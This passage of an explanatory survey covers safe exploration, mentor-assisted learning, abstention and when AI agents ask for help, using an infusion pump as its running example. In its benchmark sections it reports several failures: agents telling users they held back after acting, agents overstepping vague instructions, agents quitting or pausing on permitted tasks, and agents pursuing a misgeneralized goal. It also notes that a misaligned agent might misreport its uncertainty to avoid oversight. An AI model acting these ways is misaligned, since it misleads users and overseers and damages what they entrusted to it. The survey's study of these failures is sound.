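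The required β can be very close to 1. If the true world starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the imaginary one with 1 in a million, the theorem requires β = 0.99999999 to keep the risk of causing the event below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for an initial period, which could raise the true world's probability considerably before the agent takes over.

The protection also ends once an event has happened. After the pharmacist has given a particular combination of drugs, the theorem no longer protects against the pump giving it to a patient for whom it is fatal, unless a suitable program could recognize "this combination in this kind of patient" as a separate event.

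A pessimistic agent can do more than copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads earns 1, tails earns ½, and the mentor picks by flipping a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it picks heads more than half the time. It can prefer heads because both actions have precedents.

#### Exploring only through the mentor

After proving that thorough exploration ends in destruction or incapacity, Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee, an agent that has the same kind of mentor but is not pessimistic. It maximizes expected reward over all its beliefs and leaves exploration to the mentor. The more it expects to learn from a period under the mentor's control, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, the amount it can learn is limited, and the handovers become rare.

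Such an agent needs a separate reason to explore, because expected reward alone may not provide one. Cohen and colleagues describe a choice between an action that always gives a reward of ½ and one that gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. A Bayesian agent that values each future round 10% less than the one before should try the uncertain action at the start. But if it tries that action in round 100 and gets nothing, its expected value from any further attempt is at most 0.46, so it never tries it again, even if the action would have given 1 from round 101.

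Mentee's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, judged from Mentee's own position. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible errors, Mentee outperformed both a weak mentor and earlier agents designed to explore everything. Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who acts to one who watches and intervenes. For example, a surgeon may never carry out a dangerous sequence of steps, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but may still fail to recognize it when a machine starts it.

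Mentee and the pessimistic agent, like the Bayesian agent in the previous section, are impractical in their general form. Their reward guarantees also don't come with a rate, so a hospital couldn't calculate how much reward the pump might lose in its first million rounds. Both guarantees hold even for an agent already in a trap, so they don't rule out entering one. The pessimistic agent's safety theorem covers part of this gap, since entering a particular trap for the first time can be one of the events the agent avoids.

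### Testing a policy before using it

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner gets a different form of help. It proposes a policy and requests a roll-out, which shows what would happen if that policy were followed from the current state. The helper only has to carry out the learner's plan in a setting without real consequences, so it doesn't need to know the right action.

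In a large class of MDPs with traps, their algorithm has what they call active regret of order √T over T rounds and needs only about log T steps of roll-outs. For a million rounds, that is regret on the order of 1,000 and roll-outs on the order of 14 steps, ignoring constants. The regret bound also depends on a parameter of the environment, so the actual regret may be much larger. In small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than two standard methods that explore on their own.

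For a pump, a roll-out would need an accurate simulation of the patient. If the simulation leaves out a rare drug interaction, the learner can test a fatal policy, see a good result and then use that policy on the patient. A pharmacist who knew about the interaction could have prevented the error by refusing.

### Choosing among the methods

The methods differ mainly in what a designer has to know beforehand and in what the help consists of:

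| Method | States | Required in advance | Computation | Help | Reward guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance test with an online learner | Infinite | A distance measure and a class that contains the mentor's policy | Easy for thresholds, costly in general | Mentor with any fixed policy | Close to the mentor's, with a rate |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Finite | A finite list that contains the truth | Feasible for short lists | Mentor who is always safe and sometimes optimal | Close to the best possible, with a rate |
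| Pessimistic agent | Any history | Prior beliefs that include the truth | Intractable in general | Mentor with a policy among those considered | At least the mentor's eventually, from the current position |
| Mentee | Any history | Prior beliefs that include the truth | Intractable in general | Mentor with a policy among those considered | At least the mentor's eventually, from the current position |
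| Active roll-outs | Finite | No safe policy | Feasible in small grid worlds | Someone who can run the learner's policy harmlessly | Regret of order √T, depending on the environment |

The theorems require only that the mentor follow some fixed policy, but a hospital should not accept just any fixed policy. Like the distance test, the pessimistic agent is only as safe as its mentor, because it treats anything the pharmacist has already done as a precedent.

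If the states are continuous and a sensible distance is available, the distance test is the only method in the table with both a workable algorithm and a rate. Its bound is useful mainly when one or two attributes describe the state and the pump's decisions have few lasting effects besides the risk of catastrophe. A designer who can reduce the problem to a few well-understood possibilities has more to gain from delegative reinforcement learning, especially if the staff are safe but slow to adopt better treatments. The designer should first check whether the true situation could fall outside those possibilities, because Kosoy's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

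## Acting when nobody can be asked

All the methods in the previous section rely on outside help, even if the helper only has to run a simulation. But a pump in a patient's home may have to choose an action at three in the morning, when no pharmacist is on call. It can still learn if it has a safe fallback, an action that the designer knows to be acceptable in every situation even if it achieves little. Plaut points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the fallback can be something other than doing nothing. For the pump, it could be a low maintenance rate that every patient tolerates.

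### Commit or abstain

Liaw and Plaut model this situation in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, the learner sees an input and either commits, which means following a policy it already has, or abstains, which means using the fallback. The model has four rules:

- Abstaining always earns 0.
- Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.
- The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at one completely familiar input, the origin.
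- After committing, the learner sees the reward with some random noise. After abstaining, it learns nothing, whereas the abstaining pump discussed earlier received the correct label.

For the pump, the policy is the manufacturer's dosing program, which works well for a typical patient. The input describes tonight's patient, and its distance from the origin measures how unusual that patient is.

The third rule makes learning possible without a mentor because it limits the harm a single test can do. At distance 3, for example, committing loses less than 3L. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the learner has no such limit and no safe fallback. Earlier methods with a fallback generally assume that the harm in any one round is bounded and that the fallback meets the safety requirement by a known margin.

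Regret here is measured against whichever of the two actions is better in each round, and the goal is to keep it sublinear. Inputs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution.

### Why the first test must depend on the input

Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can cause infinite expected regret. Suppose that committing at distance r from the origin earns 1 − L · r and abstaining earns 0. A learner that always commits in the first round earns L · r − 1 less than it would have by abstaining, so its expected regret is at least L times the average distance, minus 1. If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret. Later rounds can't reduce it because no round has negative regret.

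An average can be infinite even when every input is finite. Under the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, about 6% of inputs are more than 10 units from the center, 0.6% are more than 100 and 0.06% are more than 1,000. Each tenfold increase in distance makes the losses ten times larger and ten times rarer, so with L = 1 each increase adds about 1.5 to the expected loss. The distance has no upper limit, so the expected loss is infinite.

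Abstaining for a fixed number of initial rounds doesn't help, and neither does committing with a fixed probability. The learner has to consider how unusual the input is. On a bounded scale, the expected loss from a reckless first test is finite, but it can be very large if L is large.

### When every input is unfamiliar

Caution can't help if all inputs are too far from the origin. Suppose every input is at distance T, the number of rounds, and a coin flip decides between a good world, where committing always earns 1, and a bad world, where it earns 1 − L · T.

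Until the learner commits for the first time, it sees exactly the same things in both worlds, so its probability q of ever committing is the same in both. If it commits, there is an even chance that it is in the bad world, where one commitment costs L · T − 1. If it never commits, there is an even chance that it is in the good world, where it misses a total reward of T. Its average regret is therefore at least

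q · (L · T − 1)/2 + (1 − q) · T/2

which is never below the smaller of (L · T − 1)/2 and T/2. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, that is 499.5, so in at least one of the two worlds the regret is that high. Since the bound grows in proportion to T, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret.

The proof works only if the distance grows with T. If every patient were at distance 20, one test would lose less than 20L, and the benefits of a long enough run could outweigh that loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed horizon. A loss of 1,000 can cancel all the reward from 1,000 rounds, but it is only 0.1% of the possible reward from a million. A patient's death doesn't become less serious because the pump stays in use longer. Sublinear regret is therefore a much weaker guarantee than the subconstant regret of the catastrophe model.

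### Testing only inside a trusted region

The learner that Liaw and Plaut propose works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin. Always abstain outside it.
2. Divide the region into bins. With n attributes, these are n-dimensional cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. Inside the region, commit unless the results so far show that the bin is harmful. For this, the bin's average reward must stay below zero even after adding one margin for noise and another for differences within the bin. From then on, always abstain in that bin.

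With one attribute and a million rounds, the radius is 13.8 and each bin is 0.01 wide, so there are about 2,760 bins. If L and the noise level are both 1, a bin with an average reward of −10 closes after two commitments. A bin with an average of −1 closes after about 115, and one with an average of −0.1 after nearly 14,000. So the pump stops quickly where its policy does great harm, but may continue for a long time where the harm is slight.

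Inside the region, this learner experiments as readily as an ordinary one, and its only safeguard is where it draws the boundary. The radius can grow with the horizon because the loss from one test is at most about L · ln T, which is small compared with T. But the radius doesn't depend on L. If L is 100, the loss from a single test near the edge can be almost 1,400. A designer who can't accept that should choose a smaller region, though the learner will then abstain more often.

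### The regret bound

The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ is the noise level. The first term covers mistakes inside the region. The second covers benefits that the learner misses by abstaining outside it, at most 1 per round.

For any fixed distribution, the second term grows more slowly than T, but it can still be large. With Cauchy inputs and a million rounds, about 4.6% of inputs fall outside the region, so the pump abstains about 46,000 times for this reason alone. With a trillion rounds, the share is still 2.3%. If the distance has thin tails like those of a normal distribution, the second term is negligible when T is large. A designer who knows that the tails are heavy can reduce this term by letting the radius grow as a small power of T instead.

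The first term depends heavily on the number of attributes. A learner that always abstains has regret of at most T, so the bound is useful only when it is below T. The table shows only the first term, with L = σ = 1 and constants omitted.

| Attributes | Growth of regret, ignoring logarithms | Rounds before the bound falls below T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 4 × 10²¹ |
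| 10 | T^(11/12) | 10³⁹⁴ |

At 1,000 decisions a day, even the number of decisions in the first row would take more than 1,000 years to reach. The bound shows that cautious learning without a mentor is possible in principle, but it can't be used to certify a particular pump.

The learner also must know L, σ and T, whereas the distance test with a mentor doesn't need L. The doubling trick can replace knowledge of T, but Liaw and Plaut leave unknown L and σ to future work. They also suggest that the learner could do better by using results from neighboring bins and by enlarging the region around bins found to be beneficial.

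### What the simulations found

Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations with one attribute and up to 500,000 rounds, repeating each setting ten times. They compared their learner with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard algorithm that explores without regard to distance. They drew inputs from either a normal or a Cauchy distribution. The existing policy's reward was either 1 everywhere or 1 − r at distance r.

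When the policy worked everywhere, caution brought no benefit, but the cautious learner and the standard algorithm both did well. When the policy got worse with distance, always committing did terribly, and always abstaining missed the benefits near the origin. The standard algorithm did well with normally distributed inputs because very unusual ones rarely appeared. With Cauchy inputs, the standard algorithm's losses were enormous, while the cautious learner learned where to commit.

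These simulations illustrate the theorems under conditions that satisfy their assumptions. They don't include another risk-sensitive method, because Liaw and Plaut found none that allowed a fair comparison. They also don't test what happens when the designer underestimates L or when the inputs change over time.

### Language models that may quit

A language-model agent uses tools such as email or a bank's transfer service to carry out a user's instructions. It too can stop when a task looks dangerous. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling agents they can stop makes them safer. It used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools, so no real money or data is at risk. The instructions are well-meant but leave out something important. In one example, a user wants to move all their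 Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

Twelve models attempted every task under three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting, and the second told the agent it could quit at any time. The third told the agent it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or lacked the information to act safely, but must not quit if a definitely safe action was available or it could safely gather more information. A researcher who didn't know the benchmark wrote these instructions.

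A language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Average changes from the baseline were:

| Prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Specific instruction to quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Results varied widely across models. With the specific instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o's safety score rose by 0.97, but its helpfulness fell by 0.31. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly. On average, the six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open models gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful.

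#### How far to trust the result

The experiment lacks an important control, a prompt that stresses safety without offering the option to quit. Plaut, who supervised the work, says that without it nobody can tell whether quitting helped or whether any reminder to be careful would have done the same. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the option matters. In tests of medical language models, an explicit option to abstain led to safer abstention, while larger models and advanced prompting helped little.

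The result also comes from a single benchmark, in which Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, both simulated the tools and assigned the scores. The safety scoring instructions cover only the risks of tool calls that the agent carried out, so an agent that quits before doing anything risky gets full marks whatever happens to the user. If every task that Claude 4 Sonnet quit received a 3, those tasks would account for 2.17 of its 2.22 points.

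Helpfulness scores had little room to fall, because every model except GPT-5 scored below 1.2 under the baseline prompt. A score of 1 means there is only a small chance that the agent accomplished the task. ToolEmu also can't measure how often an agent would quit a clear, safe task, because all of its instructions leave something out.

In *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), 24 of the 144 scenarios gave the agent all the information and permission it needed. GPT-4o completed 19 of these without a safety prompt, but only one when a prompt told it to pause before risky steps. Other models, including GPT-5.4-mini, completed more with the prompt than without it, so a designer has to measure the effect for each model. When a separate program checked every tool call before it ran, GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24 permitted tasks. With this program, 90% of the hazardous scenarios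 ended in a block or a pause, compared with 83% under the safety prompt.

### When abstaining is no refuge

Abstaining protects the user only if the fallback is safe in the current situation. A patient who depends on a drug to maintain blood pressure can die if the pump delivering it stops. The poisoned patient with two unlabelled vials has no safe fallback. ToolEmu's safety score would not reflect this kind of harm.

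The regret bound would not include it either, because each abstention counts for at most 1. In the example with Cauchy inputs, the pump abstains about 46,000 times outside its trusted region. If the fallback killed one patient in 10,000, we would expect four or five deaths that the bound does not include.

An agent can also stop too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should act in one but stop or ask for clarification in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the traveler without a seat. Models were no more likely to stop correctly on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only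 involved finding information.

A safe fallback therefore has to exist at every stage of a task, not only at the start. The travel agent can keep one available by finding a new seat before it cancels the old one. The pump's designer has to check what happens if the pump switches to the maintenance rate halfway through a dose, or while a patient depends on a higher rate. If no safe action exists in one of these situations, the designer has to keep the pump out of that situation or make sure someone can be reached.

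## Testing whether an agent knows when to ask

Having someone to ask helps an agent only if it asks in time. The mentor theorems assume that it will, because their distance test detects every unfamiliar request. A trained agent must rely on weaker signals, such as its own confidence. Tests from 2026 show that language-model agents often fail to ask at the right moment, and experiments with video games help explain why.

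### How well current agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack information. Annotators took 300 software and database tasks and, in each, removed three to five essential details or made them unclear. For example, one database task asks for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question another language model playing a person, which revealed a detail only when asked about it specifically. The table shows results for the database tasks, where a model passes if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

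| Model | Passed with all details given | Passed when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Share of questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

On the software tasks, pass rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. These drops make the agents seem to ask less often than they do, because solving a task requires every missing detail. An agent with an independent 60% chance of noticing each of four gaps finds all four in only 13% of attempts. The last two columns measure asking more directly. Their harmonic mean, which the benchmark calls Ask-F1, penalizes an agent for asking about everything. An agent that finds four of five gaps but asks 50 questions to do so scores only 14.5%.

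Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database before asking questions, but only 11% when it had to ask everything at the start. It also didn't always ask when it noticed a gap. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models have since replaced all four, and training can improve this skill. The same researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions on the other.

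#### Asking too late

The answer to a clarifying question can become less useful as the agent works. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left out part of an instruction and supplied it at a fixed point in the task. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the intended goal succeeded 40% of the time, counting the best of three attempts. Agents that learned it after 10% of the work succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as those that knew it from the start. Those that learned it after 30% of the work succeeded 50% of the time, and learning it after 70% no longer helped.

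Information about which data to use stayed useful longer, but agents that received it after 90% of the work succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never received it. The samples are small, with at most 28 combinations of task and model for each type of information.

The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the halfway point, an answer about the goal has lost most of its value.

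The best time to ask also depends on the person who answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who supervises several agents, each of which can search for missing information or ask for it. Once an agent has finished all the work it can do without the information, its best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. An agent with more independent work left may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits. A test with an instantly available mentor doesn't measure how well an agent accounts for that wait.

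#### Judging an action and taking it

Many evaluations show a model a proposed action and have it judge whether to proceed. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that such tests overstate how often agents ask before acting. Ten models judged 48 scenarios, then received the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when it had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differ in several ways, including whether the prompt mentions permission, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

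Agreement with human annotators can also mislead. DelegationBench contains 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. Pochampally wanted to show that a high agreement score doesn't prove that an agent notices what matters. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule under which the agent asks whenever certain risky words appear. The rule agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' decisions changed in 22 to 34.

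In the same study, when a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. A hospital that wants approval for every dose above 0.5 should therefore write that down instead of relying on the agent's judgment. The agent still needs judgment for cases that no written rule covers.

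#### Warning signs that don't change behavior

Coding agents often guess when an instruction is vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and varied how clearly the instruction named the action and its target. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

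Most of these instructions were deliberately vague, so the figures don't estimate error rates in ordinary use. The experiment also ran without the prompts that normally ask a user to confirm each action. Those prompts may protect users less than they seem to, since Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of them. Asking a mentor more often does little good if the mentor approves almost everything.

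Agents also continue after they have seen evidence of a problem. In some of Liu and colleagues' paired tasks, the problem appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent went ahead even though a tool had already returned the relevant evidence. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have stopped, it acted and then told the user it had held back. A tester therefore has to check the record of actions as well as the final message.

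### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Language models learn from so much data that it is hard to say what is unfamiliar to them. In a video game, a researcher can control exactly what is unfamiliar to the agent. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent jumps over gaps and avoids monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent often runs past it to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

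More varied training prevents this failure. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere. But designers can vary only what they think to vary, so it is still unclear whether an agent would notice a change nobody foresaw.

#### Asking for one action at a time

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gave the CoinRun agent a mentor, a second program trained on levels with moved coins. In each time step, the agent could act on its own or ask the mentor for a single action. They ran 1,000 levels for each setting and compared three ways of deciding when to ask:

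- Five rules used the agent's probabilities for its possible actions. One asked whenever the highest probability fell below a threshold.
- Two versions of Deep SVDD, a method that learns a compact region around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it, looked for unusual situations. One version examined the raw image and the other the agent's internal representation of it.
- A baseline asked at random in each step, with the same probability throughout.

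All the agents that could ask for help collected more coins than an agent that never asked. But random asking clearly beat the five probability rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD. The agent with a probability rule rarely asked when it came across the misplaced coin. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

To test whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs on the test levels themselves to decide when the mentor should act. Both far outperformed every other method. The program that received the raw image called the mentor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation did not respond to the coin and called the mentor near ledges, where coins often lay. This suggests that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin.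 Training had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end, which it could do without recognizing a coin. A rule that uses only this representation can't react to a misplaced coin at any threshold.

#### Handing over the rest of the level

A follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarizes, changed the setup so that the mentor takes over for the rest of the level as soon as the agent asks, and the random baseline decides at the start of each level whether to ask. Two simple rules did best. One asks when the agent's highest action probability is low, and the other asks at random at each step. An ensemble, which looks for disagreement among several models, didn't beat the baseline, and neither did Deep SVDD.

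The probability rule may do better here than in 2024 because the agent now needs to ask only once at the wall. The mentor can then walk back and collect the coin, whereas the earlier mentor gave only one action per question.

Asking at random in each step did best, although it ignores what is on the screen. It works because levels that go badly last longer. If the agent asks with probability 0.5% in each step, finishes a successful level in 50 steps, and otherwise waits at the wall until step 500, it asks in 22% of the levels it would have solved alone and in 92% of those where it gets stuck.

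This advantage depends on the wall being harmless. If the wall killed the agent at step 60, the agent would ask in time in only 26% of the bad levels, hardly more often than in the good ones. An infusion pump following the same rule would call the pharmacist when a treatment was taking unusually long. That can help if the treatment is ineffective, but the call would come too late if the first dose were fatal.

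### YRC-Bench

CoinRun is only one game, so its ranking of methods might not hold elsewhere. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, is named after the problem of learning to yield and request control. At each step, a program decides whether a novice or an expert acts, so the novice can also regain control.

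The designer has to choose the rule without access to the expert or the test conditions, as may happen before a real release. Danesh and colleagues get around this with a rehearsal:

1. They train a weakened novice on only a few of the training tasks, so that it does badly on the rest.
2. The original novice, which has mastered the training tasks, plays the expert.
3. They try out each candidate rule with this pair on the training tasks and choose the one that scores highest.

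A pump's designer could do the same by training a weaker pump on one ward's requests and letting the full pump advise it on the other wards' requests. To make the weaker pump realistic, the designer needs a rough idea of how badly the full pump will do after release. Danesh and colleagues left out several environments where they couldn't get a good match.

The score subtracts a penalty for each step the expert controls and averages over several penalty sizes. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability was among the strongest methods. Rules based on the novice's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

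To estimate the best achievable performance, they again trained a program directly on the test conditions with the expert present. Most methods fell well short of it, especially in the video games and robot tasks. Using the real test conditions to choose among the existing rules helped little in most environments, but replacing those rules with ones learned under test conditions brought large gains in 10 of the 19. The rehearsal therefore seems to work reasonably well, and the main weakness is that a threshold on a single confidence score can't express a good policy for asking.

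### What a language model's probabilities reveal

A designer could also use a language model's probabilities to decide when it should ask for help. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each answer letter and picks the most probable one. If the model is calibrated, answers with a probability of 80%, for example, are right 80% of the time.

Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (2025). Models without further training for conversation were well calibrated, but chat models were not, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated than less capable ones. In both types, a model's top answer was more likely to be right when the model gave it a higher probability, and this relationship was stronger in more capable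 models.

A rule for asking only needs the model to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. These probabilities are badly calibrated, but a rule that asks below 0.85 catches every error and asks no unnecessary questions. The designer has to find that threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers, because a rule that asks below 0.5 would never trigger.

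A threshold chosen on one set of questions may not suit another, and an agent's task is rarely a single multiple-choice question. In a task with many steps, such as CoinRun, an agent can be confident about how to reach the wall but fail to detect that the wall is the wrong goal.

### A test to run before release

A designer can combine these lessons in one test, which plots the agent's average return against the share of rounds in which it asks:

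1. Collect cases that differ from the training data, including some where the agent's habits and the intended goal lead to different actions. Let the agent act on them in a simulation, with the tools it will really have.
2. For each rule, try a range of thresholds chosen on separate data. Plot the average return against the share of rounds with a question, and count every round in which the mentor has control.
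3. Draw a straight line from the result for never asking to the result for always asking. This is what the agent would achieve by handing over whole cases at random. Add a curve for asking at random in each round.
4. Repeat the test in a version where pursuing the wrong goal does irreparable harm, and plot the share of runs without a catastrophe as well. In CoinRun, Plaut suggests, the agent could die when it reaches the wrong goal.
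5. Record whether each question came before or after the first harmful action.

Suppose the pump decides 80% of unfamiliar requests correctly and the pharmacist decides 98% correctly. Handing a random 20% of requests to the pharmacist raises overall accuracy to 83.6%. A rule that reaches 90% with the same number of questions is better than chance at selecting which requests to hand over, since random selection would have to hand over 56% of them to do as well. With 1,000 test requests, chance can move a result near 85% by about two percentage points either way, so smaller differences between rules mean little.

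The most relevant part of the curve is where the number of requests sent to the pharmacist matches the number the pharmacist can answer. If the pharmacist can answer 32 of 1,000 requests a day, the designer should compare rules at about 3%, even if another rule has a better average over the whole curve. A rule trained on the test cases can show how much room there is for improvement, but the designer must not report its result as the pump's expected performance.

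The fourth step can reverse the ranking. Asking after the patient reacts badly may work very well in a simulation where the pharmacist can always correct the dose, but it is useless if the first overdose kills the patient.

### Rare and adversarial inputs

Even a perfect result on this test leaves room for rare failures. If the pump asks correctly in all of 1,000 unfamiliar cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In the earlier example with a million requests, the miss rate had to be below 0.1% to keep fatal errors from outweighing the rest of the regret bound. Confirming that would take about 3,000 cases in which the pump should ask, with no misses. Confirming a rate below one in a million would take about three million. These figures assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, which is doubtful for situations that nobody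 foresaw.

An adversary needs only one input on which the agent is confident and wrong. A designer can hire people or train programs to search for such inputs, as researchers did with the Go programs, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist.

The test also assumes that the agent will behave after release much as it did in the simulation. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut therefore proposes asking for help as part of training an agent, not as a way to catch one that is already working against its designers.

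## Running a learner that keeps learning after release

The guarantees in earlier sections hold only under conditions that the operator has to create and maintain. An operator that can't tolerate a single error needs a mentor who answers in time, consistently and safely. A designer can examine each condition before release. Companies that run coding agents and driverless cars already deal with these conditions in practice, and reports on their systems show where the conditions tend to fail.

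### Whether single errors are recoverable

An ordinary mistake or regret bound is enough if no small group of decisions matters much. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such a setting low-stakes, meaning that only average behavior matters, over a period much longer than the operator needs to collect new data and retrain the system. When the inputs change, the learner may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the total loss becomes large.

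Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, including its later consequences, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one. Christiano's goal is a total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, of at most order

ρ · k · √T

This is an ordinary regret problem because the total loss is the sum of the losses from each round, none of which exceeds ρ. The loss in round t is the value lost by having the real system, instead of an ideal one, make that round's decision, assuming the ideal system makes every later decision. Standard training methods achieve regret of order √T when losses are convex (roughly bowl-shaped). For neural networks, Christiano has only a heuristic argument that a training method which fails to find the best network also limits the ideal system it could have produced.

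The delay k matters a great deal. With a million requests at 1,000 a day, √T is 1,000. The pump's worst possible loss is ρT, so the bound as a share of that loss is k/√T, ignoring constants:

| Delay before the pump learns from a decision | k | Bound as a share of the worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 7,000 | over 100%, so no guarantee |
| One day | 1,000 | 100%, so no guarantee |
| Five hours | 208 | 21% |
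| One hour | 42 | 4% |

Fast retraining can't compensate for a large ρ. Even if the pump learned from each decision immediately, the bound would allow as much loss as 1,000 of the worst possible decisions. That means about 17 hours of delay over nearly three years if the worst decision delays a treatment by one minute, but 1,000 deaths if it kills a patient.

The coding company Cursor operates close to the low-stakes setting. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor trains its model Composer on users' responses to the live version and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour and can usually undo a bad one. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. That would increase the delay before feedback and the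 damage an agent can do before anyone looks.

Sorting a system's actions by whether someone can undo them makes more sense than labeling the whole system low-stakes or high-stakes, because a system whose actions are mostly harmless can still take some harmful ones. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) classified nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions. An agent can learn by trial and error on actions that someone can undo and follow stricter rules for the rest. Anthropic classified each action separately, so it could have missed a series of reversible actions that together do permanent harm.

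Christiano warns that low-stakes settings can be dangerous too, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. A pump might give slightly too much of a drug for years. If the reviewers don't recognize the slow damage to patients' kidneys, they will keep marking those doses as correct, and retraining will reinforce the error.

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. Christiano assumes that a judge can recognize catastrophic behavior during training, but that the learner has no time to consult the judge while acting. He suggests a rehearsal before each real episode, in which a second program plays the role of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. If it succeeds, the learner trains on that failure and the rehearsal starts again. The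 learner acts for real only after the second program has failed a set number of times.

Christiano doesn't expect this to work on its own, since the real environment may produce a situation that the second program never found. The method also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. In the mentor theorems, the learner can ask for help while it acts, which makes the problem easier but requires someone to answer.

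### Whether answers arrive in time

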